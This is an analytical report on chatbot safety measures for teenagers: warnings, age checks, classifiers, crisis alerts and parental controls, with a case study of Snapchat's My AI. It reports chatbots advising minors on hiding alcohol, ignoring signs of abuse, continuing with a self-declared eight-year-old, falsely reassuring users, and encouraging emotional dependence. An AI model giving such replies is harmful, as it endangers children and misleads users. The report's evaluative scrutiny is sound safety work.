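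Whether users spot wrong medical advice depends heavily on what they already know. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 adults, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, fifteen chatbot answers about common health problems. Only 11% accepted the wrong answer about heartburn as accurate, but 36% accepted the wrong one about a headache with disturbed vision. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, but this is weak evidence either way because the disclaimers differed in wording and were not varied independently of the rest of the answer. The researchers also judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's review. Still, the gap between heartburn and headache is plausible, and it suggests a problem with any notice that leaves users to decide what to check.

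Moving the notice or making it bolder may not help much. Todkar had 52 people read short texts on finance, health and AI with a disclaimer in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top, or with no disclaimer. They then rated the disclaimer's influence on them from one to five. The averages ranged from 3.12 to 3.40, with no significant effect of placement. The lowest average was for texts with no disclaimer, so people reported moderate influence from something they hadn't seen. The experiment is therefore better evidence that self-reports are an unreliable measure of a warning's effect than it is about where to put one.

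### Doubts and sources attached to a single answer

Expressing doubt in the answer itself can have a much larger effect than a warning beneath it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied how often people rely on a model's answers to trivia questions when they could look the answers up instead. People relied on the model 4% of the time when its answer began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I would say it's", and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase, but a 92-point gap is too large to be explained by chance, even in a sample that small.

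This makes expressed uncertainty powerful but easy to misuse. If the model hedges only when it is likely to be wrong, users benefit a lot. If it hedges on everything, they will stop using answers that are mostly right, and if it never hedges, they will check too few of its answers. Zhou et al.'s subtitle refers to language models' "reluctance to express uncertainty", which one would expect from grading that rewards guesses. An operator that asks for more hedging in its system prompt cannot be sure that the model will hedge on the answers that are likely to be wrong.

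Developers can use the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words to decide where to place warnings. Bo and colleagues used the probabilities that OpenAI's API returned for GPT-4o to choose which words to highlight. But a low probability may mean only that the model could have phrased the same thing differently, for example with "large" instead of "big". Participants in the experiment did not know how the researchers had chosen the words, and highlighting was the only intervention that significantly lowered their ratings of the advice's accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues report that Steyvers and colleagues got better results by making the wording of a model's explanations match its internal confidence. This narrowed the gap between how accurate people thought the model was and how accurate it was.

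An operator could also put a confidence label next to each answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, tested this on 5,151 American adults. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose five times too high. Depending on the group, the screenshot had a label for high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), a set of sources, a combination of these or nothing extra.

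A signal of low confidence lowered the average rating of an answer's accuracy from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. This small effect was about the same for right answers as for wrong ones, so people adjusted their opinion to the label without being able to tell whether it was deserved. Such a label's usefulness is therefore limited by the accuracy of the system that assigns it, and a label that is wrong half the time would mislead as many people as it helped. Participants only rated the answers, so the experiment didn't measure how many would have taken the drug.

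Once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the labels hardly mattered. Trust rose by about half a point after a right answer and fell by 1.4 points after a wrong one, with the sharpest drops when the chatbot had seemed confident. In principle, this should encourage companies to be honest about uncertainty. But in ordinary use, nobody tells users whether an answer was right, and someone who follows bad advice to water a snake plant every day may not realize that the advice harmed it.

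Before the experiment, the team interviewed eight regular users, three of whom were 16 or 17. A 17-year-old thought a high percentage meant that the answer matched its source exactly. A 23-year-old woman assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Others took the percentage to be the probability that the answer was correct, and several changed their interpretation within an hour. The same 17-year-old said he would probably give up AI if a confident answer turned out to be wrong. Three teenagers are too few to represent their age group, but they were confused in similar ways to the adults, and a label that adults misread is unlikely to work better on children.

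Source links have produced the best results so far. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight obscure factual questions each from a set of twelve, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a right or wrong answer from a chatbot, with or without an explanation and three links.

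| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more often whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as a warning should. The bottom two rows are the most relevant to real products, because chatbots usually explain their answers. In those rows, links reduced agreement with wrong answers by about six points without reducing agreement with right ones. More than three quarters of the participants still accepted the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the figure would probably be lower for everyday questions.

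Participants clicked on a link in only about a quarter of cases. Some said that the presence of links made an answer more credible, which would be dangerous if the links were bad. All the links in this experiment led to real and relevant pages, but the 17-year-old whom Warren and colleagues interviewed had followed chatbot links to websites that were fake or did not exist. An operator that adds links therefore has to check that they work and that the pages support the answers, which takes more effort than posting a disclaimer.

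People describe themselves as more careful than this. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, 947 said they checked its answers some of the time. Both findings may be true, because someone who checks one answer in ten would be among the 947. Checking also takes effort, and one woman they interviewed said she probably wouldn't do it when she was in a rush. People often use chatbots when they are in a rush.

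### Reminders that the chatbot is not a person

An AI-identity notice addresses a different mistake from a warning about wrong answers. A user may know that a chatbot gets facts wrong and still feel that it cares about her. WUWM reported that states including New York and California want companion chatbots to repeat during use that they are not human. The notice corrects the false belief that a person is typing. It is also meant to interrupt long sessions for users who are already attached, and to weaken their feeling of a mutual relationship before it turns into emotional reliance.

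Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media at Michigan State University, doubt that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot will work. In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, they argue that most people who seek out a chatbot for company already know what it is, so they learn nothing new from the reminder. Laestadius considers it a mistake to assume that mandatory reminders will greatly reduce the risk to these users, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

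They also think that reminders could do harm. A person who turns to a chatbot because she is lonely may find it painful to be told, during a comforting conversation, that nobody is there. The reminder could then deepen her isolation. Campos-Castillo raises a more serious possibility in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, citing a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. The case shows that a user can be drawn to a chatbot even while seeing it as part of another world, but it is not evidence that a reminder contributed to the death.

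The first part of the paper's argument is strong but incomplete, because people can know something without having it in mind. A filmgoer knows that the characters are actors and cries anyway, but turning the lights on halfway through interrupts the experience. Supporters of reminders could say that they want this interruption, but nobody has established whether an interrupted user goes to bed, calls a friend, or feels worse and carries on. The paper is an opinion piece that warns of possible harm, and it would be wrong to cite it as proof that reminders hurt people.

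Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not reject reminders altogether. They expect less harm when the conversation is less emotional, so timing matters. A fixed timer cannot distinguish a user practising Spanish verbs from one describing her mother's funeral. An operator could delay the reminder during a distressing exchange, or combine it with a suggestion to contact someone the user knows, but either approach would need testing. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect the growth of emotional dependence and which wording works best.

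Operators are in the best position to run such studies. An operator could randomly assign adult users to different reminders, or none, and compare their loneliness and hours of use after two months. The same trial with minors would be harder to justify, since some of them might be in distress and either the reminder or its absence could make it worse.

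## Filters, age checks and parental controls

A warning helps only a user who acts on it. Operators also have safeguards that should work whether or not the user cooperates, and a product for teenagers may combine six kinds of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | What goes in | What comes out | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | A birthdate, account activity, a selfie or an identity document | An age, or a guess at whether the user is under 18 | A child passes for an adult |
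| System prompt | The operator's instructions, perhaps with the user's age | Replies that mostly follow them | A user talks the model out of them |
| Input and output classifiers | A message or a reply, often with a written policy | A label or a score | The harm doesn't show in any single message |
| Crisis detection and referral | Messages that suggest danger | A hotline number, advice to see someone, an alert | The software flags the danger and nothing follows |
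| Usage limits | A clock, or a count of violations | A reminder, a pause or a lockout | The user dismisses the reminder or opens another app |
| Parental controls | A parent's choices on a linked account | Blocked features and notifications | The parent never links the account |

The age check in the first row matters most, because if it misclassifies a child as an adult, the stricter instructions, teenage filters and parental alerts may never apply.

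### Establishing a user's age

The cheapest way to check age is to ask for a birthdate, as Snap does. About six weeks after My AI's launch, Snap announced in *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements* that it now gave the chatbot an age signal based on the user's birthdate, and that the chatbot would consider her age even if she never mentioned it. An eleven-year-old who entered a false birth year to join Snapchat will still get replies meant for someone older.

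OpenAI also estimates age from behaviour in its own app, ChatGPT. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active and patterns of use over time. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT applies extra protections. An adult wrongly classified as under 18 can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident of someone's age.

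In March 2026 the technology news site The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's age-classification system had classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that rate would give about 12 million of them the adult version. The figure came out because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic content, which it has since postponed indefinitely. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* reports that people inside the company had also warned that users might become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

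OpenAI could catch more minors by setting its model to classify users as minors on weaker evidence, but it would then misclassify more adults. Suppose a service has a billion weekly users, 100 million of them minors, and misclassifies 12% of the minors and 5% of the adults (the 5% is invented for this example). It would put 88 million minors and 45 million adults into the teenage version, so about a third of the people there would be adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults got stuck in ChatGPT's teenage version after the January launch. More data about each user would reduce both kinds of error, but Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* points out that collecting it moves closer to surveillance.

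The software may also miss nearly everyone in some groups, which an average of 12% would not show. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes an attempt by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing body at Common Sense Media, to get accounts with adult birthdates moved to the teenage version. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, but no account switched. They then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT replied with a remark about how people develop "at 13", and the accounts stayed in the adult version.

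The test shows that an age check can fail even after a week of obvious clues. The model that writes the replies had the user's age in its input, but this evidently didn't change the account's setting. The test doesn't give an error rate for teenagers, because testers at work may log in at different hours and have different habits than real teenagers do.

### Instructions in the system prompt

Once an operator has an age for a user, it can add the age and matching rules to the system prompt, such as a ban on romantic roleplay with anyone under 18. This is easy to do and takes effect immediately. But the instructions only change how likely the model is to give certain replies, and a determined user can sometimes get around them, as David An did when he extracted My AI's prompt.

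The operator's own instructions can also cause problems. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes harm that a model causes "by simply following user or developer instructions". Its examples are extreme, such as instructions for self-harm. A consumer chatbot is more likely to face a milder conflict. Snap, for example, told My AI to act as a kind friend. If an operator added an instruction not to encourage attachment, the two would conflict. Which one the model follows will depend on the wording and on what the user has just written, so the operator has to test them together.

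### Classifiers, and a million violations at Snap

A typical safety classifier is a small model, trained on thousands of labelled examples, that checks the user's message or the chatbot's reply. It produces a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which its software blocks the text, sends it to a reviewer or restricts the account. With a low threshold, the software misses fewer harmful messages but blocks many innocent ones.

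In spring 2023, Snap was scanning My AI conversations for what it called "non-conforming" language and adding OpenAI's moderation technology to judge its severity. Snap could temporarily block users who misused the chatbot from accessing it. The company reported that 0.01% of My AI's responses were non-conforming.

By 11 June that year, more than 150 million people had sent My AI over 10 billion messages, as Snap announced. If every message had received one reply, and the rate had stayed the same, the total would be

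10,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000,000 non-conforming replies

in under four months, or one for every 150 users. At the same rate, a teenager who sent forty messages a day would get one or two such replies a year.

The figure of one million is only an illustration, because the two numbers behind it measure different things. The 0.01% is a share of the chatbot's replies during the weeks when only paying subscribers could use it. The 10 billion is the number of messages users sent, including those from the much larger public that got access in April. Rounding alone makes the result uncertain, since 0.01% could be rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%, which would give a range of 500,000 to 1.5 million.

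The rate does not measure harm either. Snap counted any text that contained sexually explicit terms or referred to violence, illicit drugs, bullying, hate speech or several other subjects. Some of the most common cases were replies in which My AI repeated a user's own inappropriate words, which probably hurt nobody. The rate also leaves out harmful replies that the filter misses. Advice to a fifteen-year-old on where to hide beer, for example, might contain no language on Snap's list, and the harmful replies that Common Sense Media got from My AI were unlikely to trigger the safeguards.

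### A classifier that takes written rules

An ordinary classifier has its rules built in, so changing them usually means retraining it. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that takes its rules as text. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the developer writes a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and a few borderline examples. The developer's software sends the policy to the model as the system message and the text to be checked as the user message. The model produces its reasoning and then a label, which can be as short as a 0 or a 1. The operator's software determines what happens next. If the policy is too strict, the developer edits it, and the model applies the new wording to the next message.

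This flexibility requires more time and computing power. OpenAI tells developers that a traditional classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better on its task, and that each extra policy in the prompt slightly lowers accuracy. It suggests 400 to 600 tokens per policy, or a few hundred words. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for new or subtle harms where speed matters less, so it suits reviewing conversations afterwards better than checking every reply in a live chat. OpenAI itself first runs small, fast classifiers and passes on only the content they flag, so the slower model never checks messages they miss.

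Many developers find the policy harder to write than the software. In March 2026, OpenAI published a set for teenagers, which it announced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). They cover six areas:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

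Each policy in OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* is a ready-made prompt paired with a set of test cases, so a developer who changes the wording can measure the effect before release. OpenAI calls the policies "a starting point" and notes that they don't reflect all of its internal rules. Common Sense Media, which advised on the policies, welcomed them as a "safety floor" for developers who would otherwise start from nothing.

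Five of the six areas concern content that a classifier can often recognise in a single message, such as a girl asking which shops sell vapes without checking ID. Roleplay is the area closest to attachment, but a user can grow dependent on a chatbot without roleplay.

### Why emotional reliance gets past the filter

A fourteen-year-old might talk to a companion chatbot from 9 p.m. to 1 a.m. He writes that lunch was awful, nobody else gets his jokes, and he would rather stay in and chat than go to Sam's on Saturday. None of these messages breaks any of the six policies, but someone who read the whole month of chats might notice that he stopped mentioning Sam in the second week.

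A classifier that receives one message at a time can assess only the words in that message, however accurate it is. A girl may write "I'd rather talk to you" once as a joke, while a boy may write it every night for four months. The classifier can't tell these cases apart because its input doesn't include the repetition, the time of day or the things he has given up.

OpenAI's policies are also suitable for stored conversations, so an operator could have the classifier check a week's transcript overnight against a policy on emotional reliance. Someone would first have to define where enthusiasm ends and dependence begins, which is much harder than defining a graphic image. Without using a language model, the operator can also see from its records how many hours a user spends in the app, how often they return after midnight and whether this is increasing, though a student revising for exams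 might produce the same numbers.

The chatbot's replies are easier to judge individually. KORA, a child-safety benchmark, defines "parasocial attachment" as a chatbot presenting itself as a sentient friend or partner, claiming to have feelings, or starting romantic intimacy unprompted. KORA lists asking a child to keep secrets and using guilt to keep the child talking under a separate heading. A classifier could flag "please don't go, I'll be lonely" from the reply alone. That would catch a chatbot that encourages attachment, but a child may also become attached to one that is merely patient and always available.

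The organisation everyone.AI, which also advised OpenAI on its six policies, has written a policy closer to this problem. Its chief scientist, Mathilde Cerioli, described it in OpenAI's announcement as "an initial behavioral policy focused on risks like exclusivity and overreliance". Exclusivity presumably means that a chatbot presents itself as the only confidant a user needs, and overreliance that the user turns to it for too much. The policy is separate from OpenAI's six, so a developer who installs only OpenAI's has no rule on either risk. Cerioli called content policies "an important first step" and did not report how well a classifier can apply the behavioural policy.

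### Detecting a crisis and responding to it

A crisis system looks for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or similar danger. It can then add a hotline number to the reply, urge the user to contact someone, pass the conversation to a human reviewer or alert a parent. My AI shows a page of safety resources when it flags a message about mental health. Some states now require operators to have a crisis protocol, but the protocol helps little if the software doesn't work.

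Detecting risk is of little use if the system does not act on it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. OpenAI's system had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, according to court filings in his case cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers amid mounting lawsuits*. ChatGPT never ended a session or alerted anyone. Whether software should end a conversation with someone in distress is debatable, but hundreds of flags would have justified involving a person.

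Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) tested several chatbots and found that they had since become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but judged them unsafe across the wider range of conditions, including anxiety and depression. One would expect this from systems that look for clear statements. They could miss possible signs of an eating disorder, such as a girl mentioning that she is always cold and has stopped eating lunch with her friends.

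The most detailed recent figures concern ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts that summer before the launch, then repeated the same prompts afterwards. Its clinical reviewers decided which prompts called for crisis support. ChatGPT's replies to those prompts included a hotline 33% of the time in the first round but only 23% of the time in the second, Fowler reports. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%, although ChatGPT more often encouraged users to talk to a trusted adult.

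The drop in hotline referrals would be statistically clear with about 150 responses in each round. The testers may well have had that many, since they used more than 4,000 prompts in all. The cause is harder to establish because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model at around the same time. By a broader count, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals across the mental health conditions tested. ChatGPT also fell below the Institute's 95% pass mark on three of five severe harms.

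Both accounts describe the same tests, and Fowler writes as a member of the Institute, so neither independently confirms the other. The Institute takes money from industry, including makers of some products it rates, which if anything would give it a reason to be lenient. It rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

### Long conversations

Common Sense Media has also found that ChatGPT "becomes less safe during extended conversations", and in November 2025 the organization called on AI companies to fix "guardrail degradation" in long chats.

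Long conversations contain more safeguard failures partly because they contain more replies. If a safeguard fails on one reply in 200, and each failure is independent, a user has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one failure in 20 replies and about an 87% chance in 400, even though the failure rate per reply stays the same. To show that safeguards weaken during a conversation, a tester has to compare the failure rate per reply early and late in the same conversation.

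There is also good reason to expect safeguards to really weaken as a conversation gets longer. A 500-word system prompt is half the model's input when the conversation is 500 words long, but only 2% at 25,000 words. Suppliers train their models to follow the system prompt anyway, but the earlier conversation also influences the next reply, so after two hours of affectionate chat the most likely reply is another affectionate one. An operator could repeat the safety instructions at intervals or run the output classifier on longer stretches of text, at some extra cost per conversation.

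### Limits on use

The simplest remedy for long conversations is to limit their length. OpenAI reminds users to take breaks, and its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced more frequent reminders for teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT. Users can dismiss a reminder with a tap, and the announcement gave no figure for how much the reminders shorten sessions. Parents can also set Quiet Hours, during which a teenager can't use ChatGPT. My AI's "time-out" is triggered by abusive messages, so it wouldn't stop a teenager who chats politely until one in the morning.

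During Study Hours, another timed setting, ChatGPT should start new chats in Study Mode, which guides a student through a problem without giving the solution. But in the Institute's tests, it offered a "Show me the answer" button 43% of the time during hours that a parent had set. A student could also leave Study Mode by deleting the "@study" prefix that ChatGPT put in front of the question. Even a lockout that worked perfectly wouldn't stop a teenager from using a different app.

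### What parents can control

Parental controls work only if a parent sets them up. Snapchat's Family Center also requires the teenager to opt in, and the teenagers who most need supervision may be the least likely to agree. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* argues from experience with social media that these tools don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

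According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, a parent with a linked ChatGPT account can manage Quiet Hours, voice mode, image generation, saved memories and Study Mode, but cannot read the chats. Changes may not take effect immediately, and some apply only to new conversations. In November 2025, the Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit, tried an earlier version with a simulated teenage account and found delayed enforcement and weak age assurance.

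Because parents can't read the chats, they depend on OpenAI to alert them in an emergency. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested these alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Testers posing as teenagers talked explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, in conversations of up to an hour. None of the linked parent accounts received an alert. Four alerts arrived in the wider testing, all for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects.

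OpenAI disclosed afterwards that alerts can take several hours to become active on a newly linked account, which may explain some of the missing alerts, but Fowler reports failures long after that. A dozen accounts is also a small sample, and no alerts in twelve trials is compatible with a true alert rate of up to about 22%. Even that rate would be too low for a parent to take the absence of an alert to mean that all is well.

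### Which protections reach other companies' products

OpenAI's rules for its own app go further than the six policies it gives developers. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17. These principles put safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline relationships, and call for extra care in areas such as self-harm, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which accompanied the August launch, added that ChatGPT should not "encourage emotional dependence" or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

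This is meant to address the problem that the content policies miss, but the Institute found ChatGPT's answers in conversations about friendship no better after the launch. When a tester wrote that her other friends thought she talked to it too much, ChatGPT answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

A company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's API gets only part of this protection.

| Protection | In ChatGPT | In a product built on the API |
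|---|---|---|
| Safety training in the model itself | Included | Included, with the latest version in OpenAI's newest flagship models |
| Under-18 principles | Apply when OpenAI knows or estimates that the user is a minor | Uncertain; the model would at least need to be told the user's age |
| Age prediction | Runs on consumer plans | Absent; the operator arranges its own age assurance |
| Break reminders, Quiet Hours and parental alerts | Built into the app | Absent unless the operator builds them |
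| The six teen safety policies | OpenAI has fuller internal rules | Available to download, but the operator has to install them |

ChatGPT for Teens consists of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, not a separate model, so an operator can't select a teen version through the API. OpenAI does ask operators that serve minors to use any safety tools it provides for particular groups of users.

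A fifteen-year-old who moves from ChatGPT to another company's chatbot on the same OpenAI model may lose the break reminders and parental alerts without noticing any difference in how the chatbot talks. The other company could add OpenAI's rule against emotional dependence to its own system prompt in an afternoon. Building an alert that reaches a parent in time would take far longer, and OpenAI has not yet done this reliably.

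## Snapchat's My AI from launch to lawsuits

The public record on My AI is fuller than for most chatbots that run on a licensed model. Regulators in Britain and the United States have investigated it, Utah and West Virginia have sued over it, and Utah's case has made some of Snap's internal discussions public.

### The launch and its warnings

Snap announced My AI on 27 February 2023 and offered it first to subscribers of Snapchat+, the paid version of the app. According to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026), West Virginia alleges that these subscribers included thousands of teenagers and that Snap called the limited release a way to "test new features at scale".

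Snap warned about errors more bluntly in the announcement, which 9to5Mac's *Snapchat AI went rogue* (2023) quotes at some length, than in its later notices. Vice reported that users who opened the chat for the first time saw a pop-up with milder wording. The privacy page has a third version, which was online by June 2025, when Utah's lawyers consulted it.

| Notice | Claim about the design | Warning |
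|---|---|---|
| Launch announcement, February 2023 | "Designed to avoid biased, incorrect, harmful or misleading information" | "Mistakes may occur", and the chatbot "can be tricked into saying just about anything" |
| First-use pop-up | Designed to avoid the same four faults | It "may not always be successful, so don't rely on its advice" |
| Privacy page | "Designed with safety in mind" | Answers may be "biased, incorrect, harmful or misleading" |

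The privacy page's safety claim and its warning are compatible, because a product can be designed with safety in mind and still sometimes fail. But a parent can't tell from the page how much weight to give either one, so each largely offsets the other.

The page is also vague about whose work it describes. Snap calls My AI "a chatbot built on generative AI technology designed with safety in mind", where "designed with safety in mind" could describe either Snap's chatbot or the technology it licenses. The warning is about "generative AI" in general, so a reader could assume that Snap had solved the problem in its own app.

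### The Washington Post's tests

On 14 March 2023, fifteen days after the launch, the Washington Post published a column by Geoffrey Fowler on what My AI would tell teenagers. The chatbot had advised a supposed 15-year-old on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana. It had also advised a supposed 13-year-old who was planning a first sexual encounter with a 31-year-old man, when it should have treated the plan as abuse.

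Fast Company Middle East reports that in the first test the chatbot noted that the activities might be illegal, but also offered to write a school essay and explained how to keep using Snapchat after a parent had deleted the app. It also reports that the second test was run by a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that criticises the design of consumer technology. The invented girl in that test is 13 in Utah's account and 12 in West Virginia's.

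The testers needed no special skill to get these answers, since they posed as teenagers and asked ordinary questions. The handful of published conversations is too small to establish how often real teenagers got such answers.

Snap responded that the technology was experimental, according to the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand*. Utah alleges that Snap's employees privately took the findings more seriously, but their words are redacted in the version first made public. Snap released My AI to all users on 19 April, thirty-six days after the column. Utah's complaint dates the release to May, which seems to be a mistake because Snap gives the date as April.

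### Later safeguards and parental controls

The age signal Snap added before the general release did not address the failure in the Post's first test. According to Fast Company, the tester had told the chatbot it was talking to a 15-year-old, so the model already had the information the signal would supply. A user's age helps only if the system prompt or a filter uses it to change the answer.

On 16 August 2023, My AI posted a Story, a temporary public post, that appeared to show a wall and a ceiling. It then stopped responding to users, some of whom had asked whether it had become sentient. Snap called this a glitch. The incident did no known harm, but it shows how readily some users took a malfunction as a sign of sentience in a product that Snap was presenting as a friend.

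Parents had no way to turn My AI off until about January 2024. Utah alleges that parents lacked a control for the chatbot's first eight months. This is apparently the control it means, though redactions hide the exact wording. West Virginia alleges that Snap's chief executive directed that Family Center give parents "visibility but not control". That phrase fits the early version of Family Center better than the current one, which lets parents block the chatbot.

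Teenagers themselves have less choice, because My AI is on by default for every user and appears at the top of the chat list, above the user's friends. Utah acknowledges that users can now unpin My AI or clear its conversations, but alleges that they cannot remove it from the app.

### The British investigation

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, examined whether Snap had properly considered the risks to users' personal data. UK law requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The company must describe how it will use the data, identify the risks and explain how it will reduce them. A new AI product that collects children's private conversations clearly needs one.

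The ICO opened its investigation in June 2023 and issued a preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October. It provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks before launching My AI, particularly the risks to users aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have forced Snap to stop offering the chatbot in the UK until it had completed a proper assessment.

Snap revised its assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a fine or an enforcement notice. The ICO was satisfied that the new assessment complied with the law, and it warned other companies to consider such risks before they release a product.

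This mattered because Snap had to do work that the ICO thought it should have done before launch. But the ICO did not certify that My AI gave children good advice. A company can describe a risk accurately in an assessment and still build a chatbot that gives teenagers harmful advice, such as how to hide a bottle of vodka.

### The FTC's referral

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, already had some authority over Snap's privacy practices. Under a 2014 consent order, Snap must run a privacy programme and undergo an audit every two years. The agency began examining My AI during a review of Snap's compliance with that order.

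On 16 January 2025, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint to the Justice Department over the chatbot's alleged risks and harms to young users. It did not publish the complaint, so outsiders cannot assess the evidence. Snap denied the allegations and argued that the complaint raised free-speech problems under the First Amendment. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, also objected on First Amendment grounds. Four days later, President Trump took office and made Ferguson the agency's chairman.

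No lawsuit appears to have followed. The FTC page *United States of America, Plaintiff, v. Snap, Inc., a corporation, Defendant* is titled like a court case, but its timeline lists only the Commission's statement and Ferguson's. Medici List, a site that summarises company filings, also reports no further FTC action at the time of the filing it covers. The Justice Department may have dropped the matter or left it open, and Ferguson's promotion made a lawsuit much less likely.

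In September 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC ordered Snap and six other companies to provide information on how they test chatbots that act as companions and how they limit harm to children. The FTC uses such orders to gather facts, and they are not accusations of lawbreaking.

### Utah's complaint

Utah wrote to Snap in May 2025 about alleged violations of the state's privacy law and later said the company "did not cure any of the violations", the Standard-Examiner reported. On 30 June the state sued Snap in a state court in Salt Lake County. Most of the complaint is about Snapchat features other than My AI. The Utah Department of Commerce lists three counts: that Snap designed addictive and dangerous features to exploit children, deceived families about safety, and broke the Utah Consumer Privacy Act by failing to tell users about its data practices or let them opt out of sharing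 sensitive data.

Utah, which did not sue OpenAI, quotes the technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI warned that the model was "not fully reliable" and advised care in using its output. Utah argues that a company building on such a model has to add guardrails, test the product thoroughly and keep monitoring it, especially if children will use it. OpenAI published the report in March 2023, after subscribers had received My AI, but Snap still had time to consider it before the general release. However, the complaint refers loosely to "OpenAI's ChatGPT technology" and does not establish that My AI ran on GPT-4 at that point.

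Several of Utah's allegations bear directly on what Snap disclosed, and Utah has yet to prove any of them in court.

Utah alleges that in early 2025 its investigators could bypass My AI's pop-up warning by restarting the app, after which My AI opened without showing the warning or requiring them to press "okay". This is easy to check, and Snap could fix it in an ordinary update. A pop-up that users see once probably does little to make them careful. But if Utah is right, Snap cannot assume that everyone who used My AI had seen the warning.

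Utah also alleges that the sign-up page and pop-ups didn't mention a third party's involvement, and that Snap's privacy policy and list of service providers didn't name OpenAI. According to the complaint, users could learn of OpenAI's role only from a support page called *Staying Safe with My AI*. Newspapers had reported that role since launch day, but a fourteen-year-old deciding whether to confide in My AI is unlikely to have read the business news. Utah makes a similar allegation about Snap's disclosure of the role of Microsoft Advertising, which began supplying sponsored links for the chatbot's replies in September 2023.

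Some of the assurances came from the chatbot itself. When investigators used an account with a stated age of 15, My AI allegedly told them it was "safe to use" and kept their conversations secure. Utah treats this as one of Snap's false statements. Snap could reply that no employee wrote or approved the sentence, which the model may have produced only because it was a likely answer. But the user can't know that. She reads the sentence in Snap's app, from a character Snap created, and it is much more reassuring than the notice not to rely on the chatbot's advice.

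In another test, an investigator told My AI that the user was 12, a year below Snapchat's minimum age, and then that the user was really eight. The chatbot allegedly carried on and asked, "What do you like to do for fun?" This is the most troubling of the disclosure tests because it required no persistence or clever wording. A filter could have looked for a stated age below 13 and ended the chat. The result would be less serious if Snap could flag the account afterwards, but Utah's investigators say My AI failed to recognise users under 13.

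At one point in the test, the chatbot also replied that it did not have the user's age "on file". Snap had told a US Senate committee that it had programmed My AI to consider a user's age group. The two statements seem to conflict, but a chatbot's replies are poor evidence of what input it received, as the 2023 dispute over location data showed. The age signal may have been missing, or the model may have received it and given a false reply.

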